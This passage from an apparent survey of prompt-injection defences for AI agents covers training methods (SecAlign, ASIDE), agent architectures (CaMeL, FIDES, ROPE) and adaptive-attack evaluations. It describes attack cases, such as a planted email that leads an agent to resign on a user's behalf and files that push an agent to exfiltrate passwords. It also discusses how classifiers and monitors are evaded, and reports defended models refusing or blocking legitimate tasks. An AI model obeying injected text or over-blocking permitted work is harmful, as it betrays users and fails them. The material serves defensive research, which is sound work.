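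The model fails some tasks if it is too cautious. For instance, the trusted message says that a password isn't confidential, and refusing to repeat the password counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the model's average helpfulness score on safety tests dropped from 0.77 to 0.61.

OpenAI hopes that what a model learns from tasks with PINs and yes-or-no answers will carry over to emails and web pages. Early evidence is encouraging. The trained version of GPT-5-Mini resisted all the attacks in an internal set aimed at agents, up from 44%, although those attacks were fixed in advance. The training also lowered the model's win rate in chat comparisons with the older o1 from 71% to 66%, although OpenAI's summary puts the ability scores under the heading "No capability regressions".

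The lowest rank, which covers web pages and emails, is also still the hardest to enforce. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct injection but failed more often when attacks came through tools.

### Training against the wrong answer

Another line of research began with the format of the input. StruQ, short for structured queries, gives untrusted text its own labelled field and then trains the model to follow instructions only outside that field. The training examples contain a stray instruction in the data, along with the response that a model should give if it ignores the stray instruction. Training minimises

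*L* = −log *p*(*y*_w | *x*),

where *x* is the whole input, *y*_w is the desired response and *p* is the probability the model gives it.

In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argued that this objective makes a good response more likely but has little effect on the probability of any particular bad one. If a program can only answer "cat" or "dog", making one more likely makes the other less likely. But a language model with a vocabulary of *V* tokens has *V*^*L* possible responses of length *L*. StruQ stopped simple attacks, but some optimised attacks still succeeded more than half the time.

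SecAlign therefore shows the model the bad response too. Its training examples are easy to make from ordinary ones. One original task asks for a Python function that determines whether a number is prime. The researchers add a question from an unrelated task, about whether dinosaurs exist, to the end of the data. The desired response, *y*_w, is the function, and the undesired one, *y*_l, is the answer about dinosaurs. Nobody has to write an attack or grade a response. Training then minimises

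*L* = −log σ( β log [π_θ(*y*_w | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_w | *x*)] − β log [π_θ(*y*_l | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_l | *x*)] ).

π_θ is the probability under the model being trained, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which the researchers set at 0.1, controls how strongly the objective keeps the model close to its original behaviour. This objective is direct preference optimisation, a standard way to teach models which of two responses people prefer.

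At the start the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training leaves the Python function exactly as likely as before but lowers the log probability of the dinosaur answer by 30, the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × 30 = 3, σ(3) is about 0.95, and the loss drops to about 0.05. StruQ's loss would not have changed, because the probability of the good response stayed the same. In an experiment on the small model Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the bad responses to about −140, and SecAlign to about −300.

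Some of the same researchers later found that SecAlign could leave an agent unable to complete most of its tasks. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to the much larger Llama 3.3 70B and tested the result on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for assistants that use tools. Without any attack, the share of tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

Part of the problem was that SecAlign had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's input, the last instruction is often the user's own request. When one user asked the assistant to read a file of notices from a landlord and adjust a rent payment, the model returned nothing.

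Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the stray instructions at the beginning instead. It also uses good and bad responses that the model itself produced before the defensive training. Training on responses from GPT-5, a stronger model, left an attack success rate of 28.5% on one benchmark, compared with 0.5% for the model's own responses. The researchers attribute this to the model partly learning to imitate a different style when it trains on another model's responses. With both changes, the model completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, more than the original. This gain was specific to that model, which had often failed to call its tools properly.

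Such a model might lose the ability to work with text that merely looks like an instruction, so the researchers asked it to rephrase commands without carrying them out. It succeeded 78.9% of the time, against 19.8% for the original model, so the training seems to have taught it more than to skip commands. But the model still relies on the surrounding software to mark which text to trust, and offers no protection when the agent has to work that out for itself. The researchers say that strong adaptive attackers can still defeat it.

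### Giving data a different form inside the model

All the defences so far leave a word's embedding the same whoever wrote it. *ASIDE* changes this. The software tells the model which tokens are data, and the model rotates the embedding of each one before any further processing. It divides the embedding's numbers into pairs and turns each pair through 90 degrees:

(*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*)

If the embedding of "send" begins with 0.3 and 0.8 in an instruction, the rotation makes it begin with −0.8 and 0.3 in a web page. The rotation doesn't change the length of an embedding or the angles between the embeddings of data tokens, so it preserves the relations between words that the model learned in its original training. It also adds no new parameters, so the developer only has to train the model further on ordinary tasks, with the rotation in place, for it to learn to use the difference.

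The researchers left attacks out of this training to isolate the effect of the design. The average attack success rate still fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. An earlier design, which added a learned offset to the embeddings of data, gave almost no benefit.

ASIDE thus provides some of the separation that, according to the structural argument, models lack. An attacker who imitates a user's style can't undo the rotation, because the software applies it based on where the text came from. But the model's later layers still mix the two kinds of token to produce a response, and some attacks still succeed, so representing data differently doesn't guarantee that the model won't follow instructions in it. The experiments used models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than those in leading assistants.

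### Training against an attacker that learns

Methods such as SecAlign train models on attacks that the designers chose beforehand. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) showed in *CODEL* how much this can matter by rewriting 48 AgentDojo attacks. They kept the attacker's goal and the tool to be misused, but made the request part of a plausible task in which the agent took several reasonable steps before the harmful one. The success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 6.2% to 20.8%. That is a difference of only seven of the 48 attacks, but two other defences also did worse against the rewritten versions.

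OpenAI's December 2025 post describes a way to keep the training attacks from going stale. It concerns Atlas, a web browser in which ChatGPT can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the browser agent:

1. The attacker picks a harmful outcome, such as an unwanted bank transfer, and drafts text to plant in an email or web page.
2. It sends the draft to a simulator, which works out how the browser agent would respond and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions.
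3. The attacker uses the trace to revise the draft, and repeats this several times before it commits to a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for final versions that succeed.
5. OpenAI trains a new browser agent on the successful attacks, giving priority to those that the current agent fails to resist, and the search continues.

The trace helps because a harmful task can take dozens of steps, and the attacker learns little if it is told only that the attack failed. From the trace, it can learn that the agent opened the email, started the false task and gave up at the fourth step. OpenAI reports that the attacker learned to steer agents through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and found strategies that the company's human testers had not.

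In OpenAI's main example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent opened the planted email while working on the task. It treated the email's instructions as authoritative and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. OpenAI added attacks like this one to the agent's training and released the retrained version to all Atlas users. It also uses traces of these attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context.

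OpenAI thinks this gives it a lasting advantage over outsiders, who have less computing power and can't read the agent's private reasoning. The advantage is real, but it only helps with attacks that the automated attacker can find. Anthropic, whose experience differs from OpenAI's, wrote that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at discovering creative attacks. It employs a team of them alongside its own reinforcement learning.

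Yang and colleagues built a similar loop for open models, and their reward scheme shows how a developer can keep an agent from abandoning the user's task to stay safe. At each step, the agent gets 2 points for refusing an attack and loses 8 if the attack succeeds. It also gets 1.2 points for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting the step. An agent that refuses the attack and advances the task therefore earns 3.2 points. It loses 0.5 if it refuses the attack but wastes the step, and 6.8 if it obeys the attack while advancing the task. Their attacker favours attacks that the agent takes longest to act on, since those are least like the obvious commands in older training sets.

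### Checking what comes in and what goes out

A developer can also put separate checks around the model. Anthropic does this in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that many had stopped reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the two automatic checks that the company built to take over this job from users.

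The first is a probe that scans whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or file contents, before the agent receives it. If the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the probe adds a warning to be suspicious and return to the user's request.

The second is a classifier, itself a language model, that checks the agent's riskier actions before they happen. It receives the user's messages and the agent's requests to use tools, but not the tools' results or the agent's explanations. Suppose a file contains an instruction to upload the project's passwords to an outside address for "validation", and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier never receives the file, so the file's text can't influence its decision. It should block the upload, whatever the reason for it, because the user didn't ask for it.

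To save time, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. In a test on 10,000 real tool requests from Anthropic's staff, this second stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out that the classifier missed, from 1.8% to 5.7%.

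Anthropic says that the two layers "compound", because an attack has to get past the probe and then produce an action that looks both safe and authorised. How much they compound depends on whether they fail on the same attacks. The chance that an attack gets past both is

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If each of two layers misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If the second layer misses half of the attacks that get past the first, 5% get past both. If it misses the same attacks as the first, 10% get past both and the second layer adds nothing.

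Anthropic's earlier figures for its browser agent show that adding safeguards to a model can help a lot or very little. An attacker who combined many known techniques succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the safeguards from the agent's first release, and 1.4% with the improved safeguards.

Guo and colleagues tried a weaker arrangement, in which a second copy of the same model read the whole conversation, including the attack, and judged the response. Paid human attackers succeeded in 11.7% of tasks without this monitor and 7.1% with it. A monitor that caught most violations and failed independently of the model would have cut the rate much further. The experiment can't show whether the monitor shared the model's weaknesses or was just mediocre, but it gives no reason to estimate the combined failure rate by multiplying the two error rates.

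Hiding the hostile text from the classifier is a sensible way to make its failures more independent of the probe's, but they can't be fully independent, because an attack that leads to an ordinary-looking action may get past both layers for the same reason. In Willison's example, the instructions for a software package include a step where the agent runs a helper program before testing the code, and the helper steals the user's data. The instructions look like normal documentation to the probe, and running the helper looks like a normal part of the job to the classifier. Willison could not think of any version of auto mode that would stop this.

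Anthropic is more confident. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 attempts in a test by an outside company succeeded against its newest models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the same models without auto mode. The extra layers therefore had almost nothing to catch, so the test can't show how well the layers work together. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes, and Willison wants more independent confirmation.

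### Whether injection is a kind of fraud

In November 2025 OpenAI defined prompt injection as a type of social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving away access or information. In March 2026 it supported the comparison with evidence that early attackers could edit a Wikipedia article to include instructions for any AI that visited, and that models not trained against such attacks often followed them. As models improved, OpenAI said, the successful attacks became more like a con artist's stories.

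One of these, which outside researchers reported in 2025, was an email that read like a follow-up to a meeting about company restructuring. Among routine chores, it asked for an employee's name and address. It said the reader's assistant was fully authorised to submit these to a compliance system, which in fact belonged to the attacker. In tests, the attack worked half the time when a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for information about a process for new employees. OpenAI says that filters that classify incoming text as malicious or ordinary don't usually catch lies this well developed.

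The main objection is that comparing prompt injection to a confidence trick excuses a fault in the product. Miessler, in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, points out that everyone calls SQL injection a vulnerability and language models have the same architectural flaw. A company that sold a database with that flaw could not reasonably use the comparison to explain break-ins to its customers. The Decoder relies on the same point when it criticizes OpenAI and argues that fixing the flaw is the vendor's job.

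The objection has some merit when the comparison shifts work onto users. OpenAI advises them to check each confirmation request carefully, avoid broad instructions and stay logged out of sites when possible. Anthropic's research suggests that many people won't check requests carefully. The company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it.

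The restructuring email partly supports each side of the argument. The story about a compliance check is an ordinary lie that might fool a new member of staff. But only the user or the employer can authorise the assistant, and most human assistants would know that a stranger's email can't do so on their behalf. A model that accepts the sentence about authorisation has confused who is speaking, which is the error Ye and colleagues measured and the instruction hierarchy is meant to correct. Developers can fairly be expected to keep reducing such errors, even if the rest of the email resembles a scam.

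OpenAI says that most of the attempts it knows of to make ChatGPT pass secrets to a third party fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. It also expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist deception better than a person would. But it concludes that some deceptions will still succeed, so developers should look for every place where an outsider's text can influence a potentially harmful action, and limit that action.

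## The case for limiting what a deceived assistant can do

A third group of experts assumes that some attack will eventually fool the model, and designs the surrounding software so that a fooled model can't do much harm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They think careful design may achieve this even if the model stays vulnerable.

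If a design limits what a deceived assistant can do, nobody has to estimate how often the model resists attacks. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) is suspicious of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

### Three rules for an inbox assistant

An assistant that summarises new email, searches old email for background and sends replies has all three parts of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. In his example, a stranger emails the assistant to say that its owner wants password-reset messages forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. The theft requires all three parts, so removing any one of them prevents it.

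Removing an assistant's ability to send data out is difficult. An assistant without an email tool may still load a web image or show the user a link, and the address of either can contain stolen text. According to Willison, vendors have usually responded to reported attacks by blocking such routes. They can't do so for users who themselves combine tools from several makers.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from theft to other damage. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

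- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for instance by a person who approves its actions. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant much like this one. The assistant could read email only from trusted senders, such as close friends. It could run in a test environment with no real private data. Or it could read everything, but send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

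Most developers would probably restrict sending, because an inbox assistant that can't read strangers' email or real private data isn't much use. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that if the assistant may still write freely to people in the same organisation, a hostile email could make it ask a colleague to approve something dangerous or ignore a security alert. Meta accepts that its rule addresses only the most serious consequences of injection, and won't prevent a false statement in a summary.

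A stricter rule follows from David C's description of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". While a model is reading someone's text, its privileges should drop to those of the person who wrote it. A stranger can send the user a message, but can't search the user's mailbox or write to other people in the user's name. So once the assistant opens a stranger's email, it should be able to show the user a summary and do nothing else.

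Dongol's proofs cover a similar rule, in which software withdraws the risky tools for the rest of the task. The software has to do this before the assistant opens the email. If the assistant can still send messages after opening the email and looking up a private record, it can follow a hidden instruction to send that record. Withdrawing the ability to send just before the lookup is also too late, because the assistant may already hold private data from an earlier session.

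After that, the assistant can't send the reply the user may have wanted. A security proof doesn't measure this loss. Dongol notes that a monitor that blocked every action would still count as secure, so developers have to test separately whether the assistant can still do its job.

### CaMeL, step by step

These rules restrict a whole session because of one piece of text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), tracks individual pieces of data instead, so an assistant can use a stranger's text and still act afterwards. It builds on Willison's 2023 suggestion to split the work between a privileged model, which plans the task and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools.

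Suppose a user writes: "Send Bob the document he asked for at our last meeting. His address and the document's name are in the meeting notes." Bob and a contractor, Carol, can both edit the notes.

**The plan.** The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. In simplified form, it might be:

```
notes    = find_file("notes from last meeting")
address  = quarantined_model("Bob's email address", notes)
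name     = quarantined_model("document Bob asked for", notes)
document = open_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Ordinary software runs the program. At the second line, it gives the notes to the quarantined model, which returns an address. The software stores the address under the name `address`. The privileged model can use that name in its program but never receives the address itself.

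**The labels.** The software attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. The label on `address` shows that it came from notes that Bob and Carol can edit. The label on `document` might list the user and Bob as its permitted readers. A value made from two others inherits the restrictions of both. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the usual rule for readers:

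readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*), if *z* is made from *x* and *y*.

If Bob, Dina and the user may read a report, and Bob, Carol and the user may read the notes, then only Bob and the user may read a summary that draws on both.

Before each action that could do harm, the software checks the labels against a policy that a person has written in advance. For emailing a document, the policy could require every recipient to already have permission to read it. If the check fails, the software blocks the email or asks the user.

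Now suppose Carol hides an instruction in the notes to delete the user's files. The instruction may fool the quarantined model, but the files won't be deleted, because that model has no tools and the program contains no step that deletes anything.

If Carol replaces Bob's address with her own, the program runs as planned but with the wrong address, so a fixed plan alone would not have helped. The policy check stops the email because Carol isn't allowed to read the document.

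She can still do some damage. If she replaces the document's name in the notes with the name of an out-of-date price list that Bob is also allowed to read, every check passes and Bob gets the wrong file. If the program has the quarantined model draft a covering message from the notes, she can influence the wording. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user asks an assistant to email the day's schedule to a boss. An injection in the calendar can rewrite the text of the email but can't change the recipient.

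CaMeL's guarantee therefore covers which actions happen and where data goes, but not whether the content is true. It depends on people writing the right policies and labelling the data correctly, and it assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy.

Debenedetti and colleagues report in the revised version of their paper that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a modest loss in capability if AgentDojo's tasks are like those people give to assistants.

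### Simpler designs and more flexible ones

CaMeL is one of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend. Some of the others are much easier to build, and they suit products that do only one job.

| Pattern | How it limits a hostile text | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Get one of the listed actions to run, by tricking the user into entering a prompt |
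| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual model | A model without tools reads the text, and the planner handles the results unopened | Corrupt those results |
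| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | The planner writes a whole program in advance | Corrupt the data that the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | The software turns the user's prompt into a query, then removes the prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the query |

The map-reduce pattern can limit an attacker to a small gain. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. One model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can write a file that tricks the model into including it, but could have achieved the same thing by sending a fake invoice.

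Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email and calendar assistant should choose or order its actions based on untrusted text. On that view, users would lose little if the assistant fixed its plan in advance.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft. FIDES uses information-flow control, an older technique in which software labels data and checks the labels before letting the data move. It marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything made partly from untrusted data counts as untrusted. Like CaMeL, it stores untrusted text in variables, outside the planning model's context. But the planner in FIDES can choose to open a variable, which makes its whole context untrusted.

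Two policies govern what the agent may do after that. The stricter one allows a consequential action only if the agent's context is still trusted. The other allows the agent to send data out if every recipient already has permission to read it. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a manager a summary of recent emails about a project. Under the second policy, an agent that has read a hostile email could still send the summary to the manager, if the manager has permission to read everything in it, but not to the attacker.

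With these policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. When the researchers turned the policy checks off, attacks got through all the designs they tested, including FIDES, so hiding text in variables wasn't enough to protect the agent. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a simpler agent under the same kind of enforcement when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Hiding untrusted text helped FIDES complete more tasks because it kept the planner's context trusted for longer.

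### When the plan has to change

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, accept in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) that the software around a model should limit what it can do. But they doubt that a fixed plan can work in ordinary use. Suppose an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot the trend. The service replies that a new web address has replaced the one in the plan. A useful agent would read the updated documentation and switch to the new address, but an agent with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed call.

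The planner could write branches into its program, such as what to do if an address has moved, but it can't foresee every error, especially when debugging a program, where each repair changes what fails next. Branches also create a risk, because an attacker could use a false error message to steer the agent down the wrong one.

Costa and colleagues have a definition that makes the limit precise. Let *d* be everything the agent's tools might find, such as the contents of the mailbox and files, and let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that would complete the task in that case. The task is data-independent if

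⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible *d*.

A task is data-independent if at least one sequence of actions completes it whatever the files contain. Forwarding the latest email to a manager is data-independent, because the agent can forward it without reading it. Doing whatever today's to-do list requires is not, because a different list would need different actions.

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) counted only 6 tasks among AgentDojo's 97 that require the agent to revise its plan. A system could fail all 6 and still complete up to 94% of the benchmark. Xiang and colleagues use this count to argue that AgentDojo gives "a false sense of utility".

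Li and colleagues built a harder benchmark of 60 tasks. Every task requires replanning and includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a message on a checkout page telling the customer to log in first. An undefended agent based on GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks. With CaMeL, agents based on GPT-4o and the three other models in the main comparison completed none.

CaMeL's score of zero follows almost directly from the choice of tasks. It confirms that CaMeL can't do work of this kind, but doesn't measure how often people ask for it. Other defences also did badly. Two filters treated so many helpful instructions as attacks that GPT-4o completed at most 10% of the tasks with them. Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to resist injection, completed 55%, but 9% of attacks on it succeeded. Li and colleagues admit that their attacks are weak by current standards, so stronger ones may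 succeed more often.

Policies written in advance can fail too. In AgentDojo, CaMeL allows a payment only if the recipient's details come from the user. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the policy blocks this legitimate payment because the account number comes from the bill. If the user asks it to repay Joe for a bouquet, the recipient passes the check, but the agent may look up the price on the web. A malicious page could inflate the amount, because the policy doesn't restrict where the amount comes from.

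### A smaller job for the judge

From cases like these, Xiang and colleagues draw three positions:

- Agents that do complex work must be able to revise both their plans and their security policies along the way.
- Some security decisions need a language model or another learned model, but the system should strictly limit what that model can read and decide.
- Some requests are ambiguous even to a perfect model, so designers have to plan for asking the user.

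An example of such ambiguity is a request to summarise all "urgent" emails, where only the user knows what counts as urgent.

The second position is the most contentious, because a hostile text that fools the agent might also fool a model that judges the agent. Xiang and colleagues would therefore keep the hostile text away from the judge. In the billing example, the judge would receive a structured record of the task and the proposed change of address, and would decide only whether that change makes sense for the task.

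They also suggest having a model predict, before it opens a source, whether the source should contain instructions. A customer review shouldn't, unlike an installation guide, so the system would reject any instruction in the review. In another proposal, the model writes a small program that checks for the expected kind of data. If the task is to find a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program might accept only digits from the revenue column of the right table.

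These restrictions would give an attacker much less room for persuasion. But the new web address still came from outside, and a judge that sees little else may not be able to tell a legitimate address from a malicious one. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty. A bug report may include a command for reproducing the fault that looks relevant to the task but installs malware, and human programmers fall for this too.

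Their paper sets out a research direction and doesn't test a finished system. They also give up the absolute guarantee and aim instead to make easy attacks unlikely to succeed and other attacks harder to carry out. This is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic hope to achieve through training.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had already conceded that their patterns prevent agents from doing arbitrary tasks. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, so developers should build narrower ones. Xiang and colleagues write only about general-purpose agents, so the two groups disagree more about which agents are worth building than about security.

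### Checking values without fixing the plan

Some newer systems try to keep firm checks while letting the agent change its plan. In *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a model reads the user's request before the task starts and decides where each sensitive value may come from. The recipient of a payment, for example, might have to appear in the request itself, in an email from a sender the user named, or in the user's own account records. The agent can then plan freely. Before each consequential action, ordinary software checks that the sensitive values appear in a permitted source.

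This recovers much of the lost usefulness. On Li and colleagues' benchmark, an agent built on the small model GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of the tasks without a defence. With ROPE, it completed 36.7%, and a standard attack succeeded 0.3% of the time. One task was to follow the instructions in an email from John about updating some code. ROPE let the agent carry out John's steps and checked only the sensitive details.

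One of ROPE's failures came when a user asked for an electricity bill to be paid. The account number appeared only in the downloaded bill, and ROPE refused the payment because it could not tell a genuine bill from a forged one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian described the same dilemma for the refund email.

Ma and colleagues also examined all 51 standard attacks that succeeded in their experiments. In 23, the harm was in what the agent told the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. In 21, the agent used a permitted channel to send harmful content, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had told the agent to take a sensitive value from a source that the attacker could edit. Carol's misleading covering message would get through similarly, because controls on actions do little about harmful content sent to the intended recipient.

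*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool's output to a temporary worker agent. The worker returns only the values the main agent requested, in a set format, so the rest of the text never reaches the main agent. Without this separation, hostile text normally stays in the context for the whole task. In four-step tasks without a defence, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time if they appeared at the first step and 15.4% if they appeared at the second.

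With AGENTSYS, the agent completed 64.4% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 63.5% without it, and 0.78% of attacks succeeded. The researchers think a shorter, cleaner context helps the model reason. So isolation needn't make an agent less useful on tasks like AgentDojo's, though the result is only weak evidence about tasks that require many changes of plan.

The people who test these systems often have a stake in the result. Debenedetti and Tramèr helped to create both CaMeL and AgentDojo, a benchmark on which CaMeL does well. Chaowei Xiao is an author of the NVIDIA paper, the benchmark on which CaMeL scores zero, ROPE and AGENTSYS. The studies that criticise fixed plans are therefore not independent of one another, though these ties don't make the measurements wrong.

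### Whether people read approval requests

Nearly all these designs leave the decision to the user when the software can't make it. Anthropic's data from Claude Code suggest that this is a weak safeguard. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The company's experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence, because few of them refused a clearly dangerous command.

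Testers also became less attentive during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing approvals with its automatic check. But neither point is likely to account for such a large gap.

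People seem to review some requests more carefully than others. When Claude Code asks users to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time. They may be objecting to poor work more often than to danger, but they are at least reading the plans. This suggests asking people to approve fewer, larger requests.

Kolluri and colleagues designed an agent, PRUDENTIA, that can ask the user once whether to trust an email and then carry out the tasks in it. If the email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action, an agent that asks about each action will interrupt the user ten times, while PRUDENTIA can ask only once. However, a user who overlooks a hostile line in the email will approve that line too.

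The wording of the approval request also matters. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, but the software records only that the agent may send one message. A hidden instruction can then make the agent use that approval to send private data instead. If the approval is limited to the exact recipient and text, the attacker can't substitute a different message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even then, a message may hide stolen data in invisible characters, so a careful reader could still approve it.

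### What would settle the dispute over usefulness

Kolluri and colleagues write that defences such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but they think the usual comparison is unfair. It compares a contained agent that never asks for help with an undefended one that acts without asking, but in many real products the undefended agent would have to stop for approval before each consequential action.

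They therefore counted approvals, and by this measure containment makes an agent more useful. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. FIDES needed about 19, with a similar completion rate. When nobody was available to approve anything, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of the tasks, FIDES 50.1% and PRUDENTIA 59.1%.

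The result depends on the baseline. Anthropic has replaced most approval requests in Claude Code with an automatic check, and such an agent would do far better without a human than the ordinary agent in this comparison. Kolluri and colleagues also assumed that people would stop every harmful action they were asked about, which is hard to believe given the Anthropic experiment. Without that assumption, the agents that ask most often would do worse.

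Whether fixed plans are practical depends largely on how many real tasks need a change of plan, and this is the largest unknown. A system that completes 80% of the tasks whose steps it can fix in advance, and none of the others, would complete about 75% of all tasks if 6% needed replanning, as in AgentDojo, but 40% if half did. Neither benchmark measures the real proportion, because researchers chose the tasks in both.

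A developer with many users could measure this by taking a representative sample of real requests, removing private details, and sorting the requests by whether someone could have fixed the steps in advance. Researchers could then run contained and uncontained agents on the same sample, with the same current models and the same number of approvals, against attackers who can adapt to each design. The results will probably differ between products. Someone who wants the day's schedule sent to a manager loses nothing under a fixed plan, but a programmer who asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing can't use one.

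## Whether measured robustness holds against attackers who adapt

Developers who rely on training and safeguards have no proof that their defences work, so they cite measured attack success rates as evidence. The rate for the same defence can be near zero in one test and above 90% in another, depending on who attacks it and how many tries they get.

### How a test is built

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an email assistant to check for urgent messages. The inbox includes a fake marketing email with a gap for the attacker's text. The attacker's goal is to make the assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline. The researchers set all of this in advance, and the attacker writes only the text in the gap.

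A program then checks whether the assistant marked that message as read. A language model also grades the assistant's reply, because users usually see only the reply. The attack counts as failed if the reply reveals it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply revealed the attack in about half of those, so the attack success rate was 8.5%.

Attack success rates also differ in whether they are measured per attempt or per scenario. Suppose an attacker gets 100 attempts at each of ten scenarios and succeeds ten times in all. The success rate per attempt is 1%, but the share of scenarios broken could be anywhere from 10%, if all ten successes came in one scenario, to 100%, if each came in a different one.

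AgentDojo, the source of many of the figures for CaMeL and similar designs, is a benchmark with the same basic parts. Its assistant has tools such as a mailbox, a bank account and a workplace chat. Each test combines an ordinary request with an attacker's goal and hides the attacker's text in something a tool returns. A program checks whether the assistant completed the user's task and whether the attacker got the intended result.

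AgentDojo comes with a standard set of attacks, so researchers can easily compare two defences on identical text. But the set soon goes out of date, because its attacks were ones that worked on the models of their time, and later developers can train on them or on similar ones. A real attacker who runs into a new defence will write different attacks. A low attack success rate on a fixed set therefore shows that a defence stops known attacks, but gives little idea of how it will do against new ones.

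### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues measured how much adapting helps attackers. The researchers, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, took 12 well-known defences and chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each one. Two of the defences mainly target jailbreaks, and most of the others target prompt injection.

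All the attacks follow a similar loop. The attacker produces some candidate texts, scores them by how the model responds, and uses the results to produce better ones. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- a gradient method, which estimates from the model's internal numbers which changes to the text would help
- a search method, in which a language model suggests variations on earlier texts
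- reinforcement learning, which also trains the attacking model on its scores
- an online competition with more than 500 human participants

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of the automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra prompting | Spotlighting, the "sandwich", RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ, Meta-SecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% for Meta-SecAlign, 100% for the other two |
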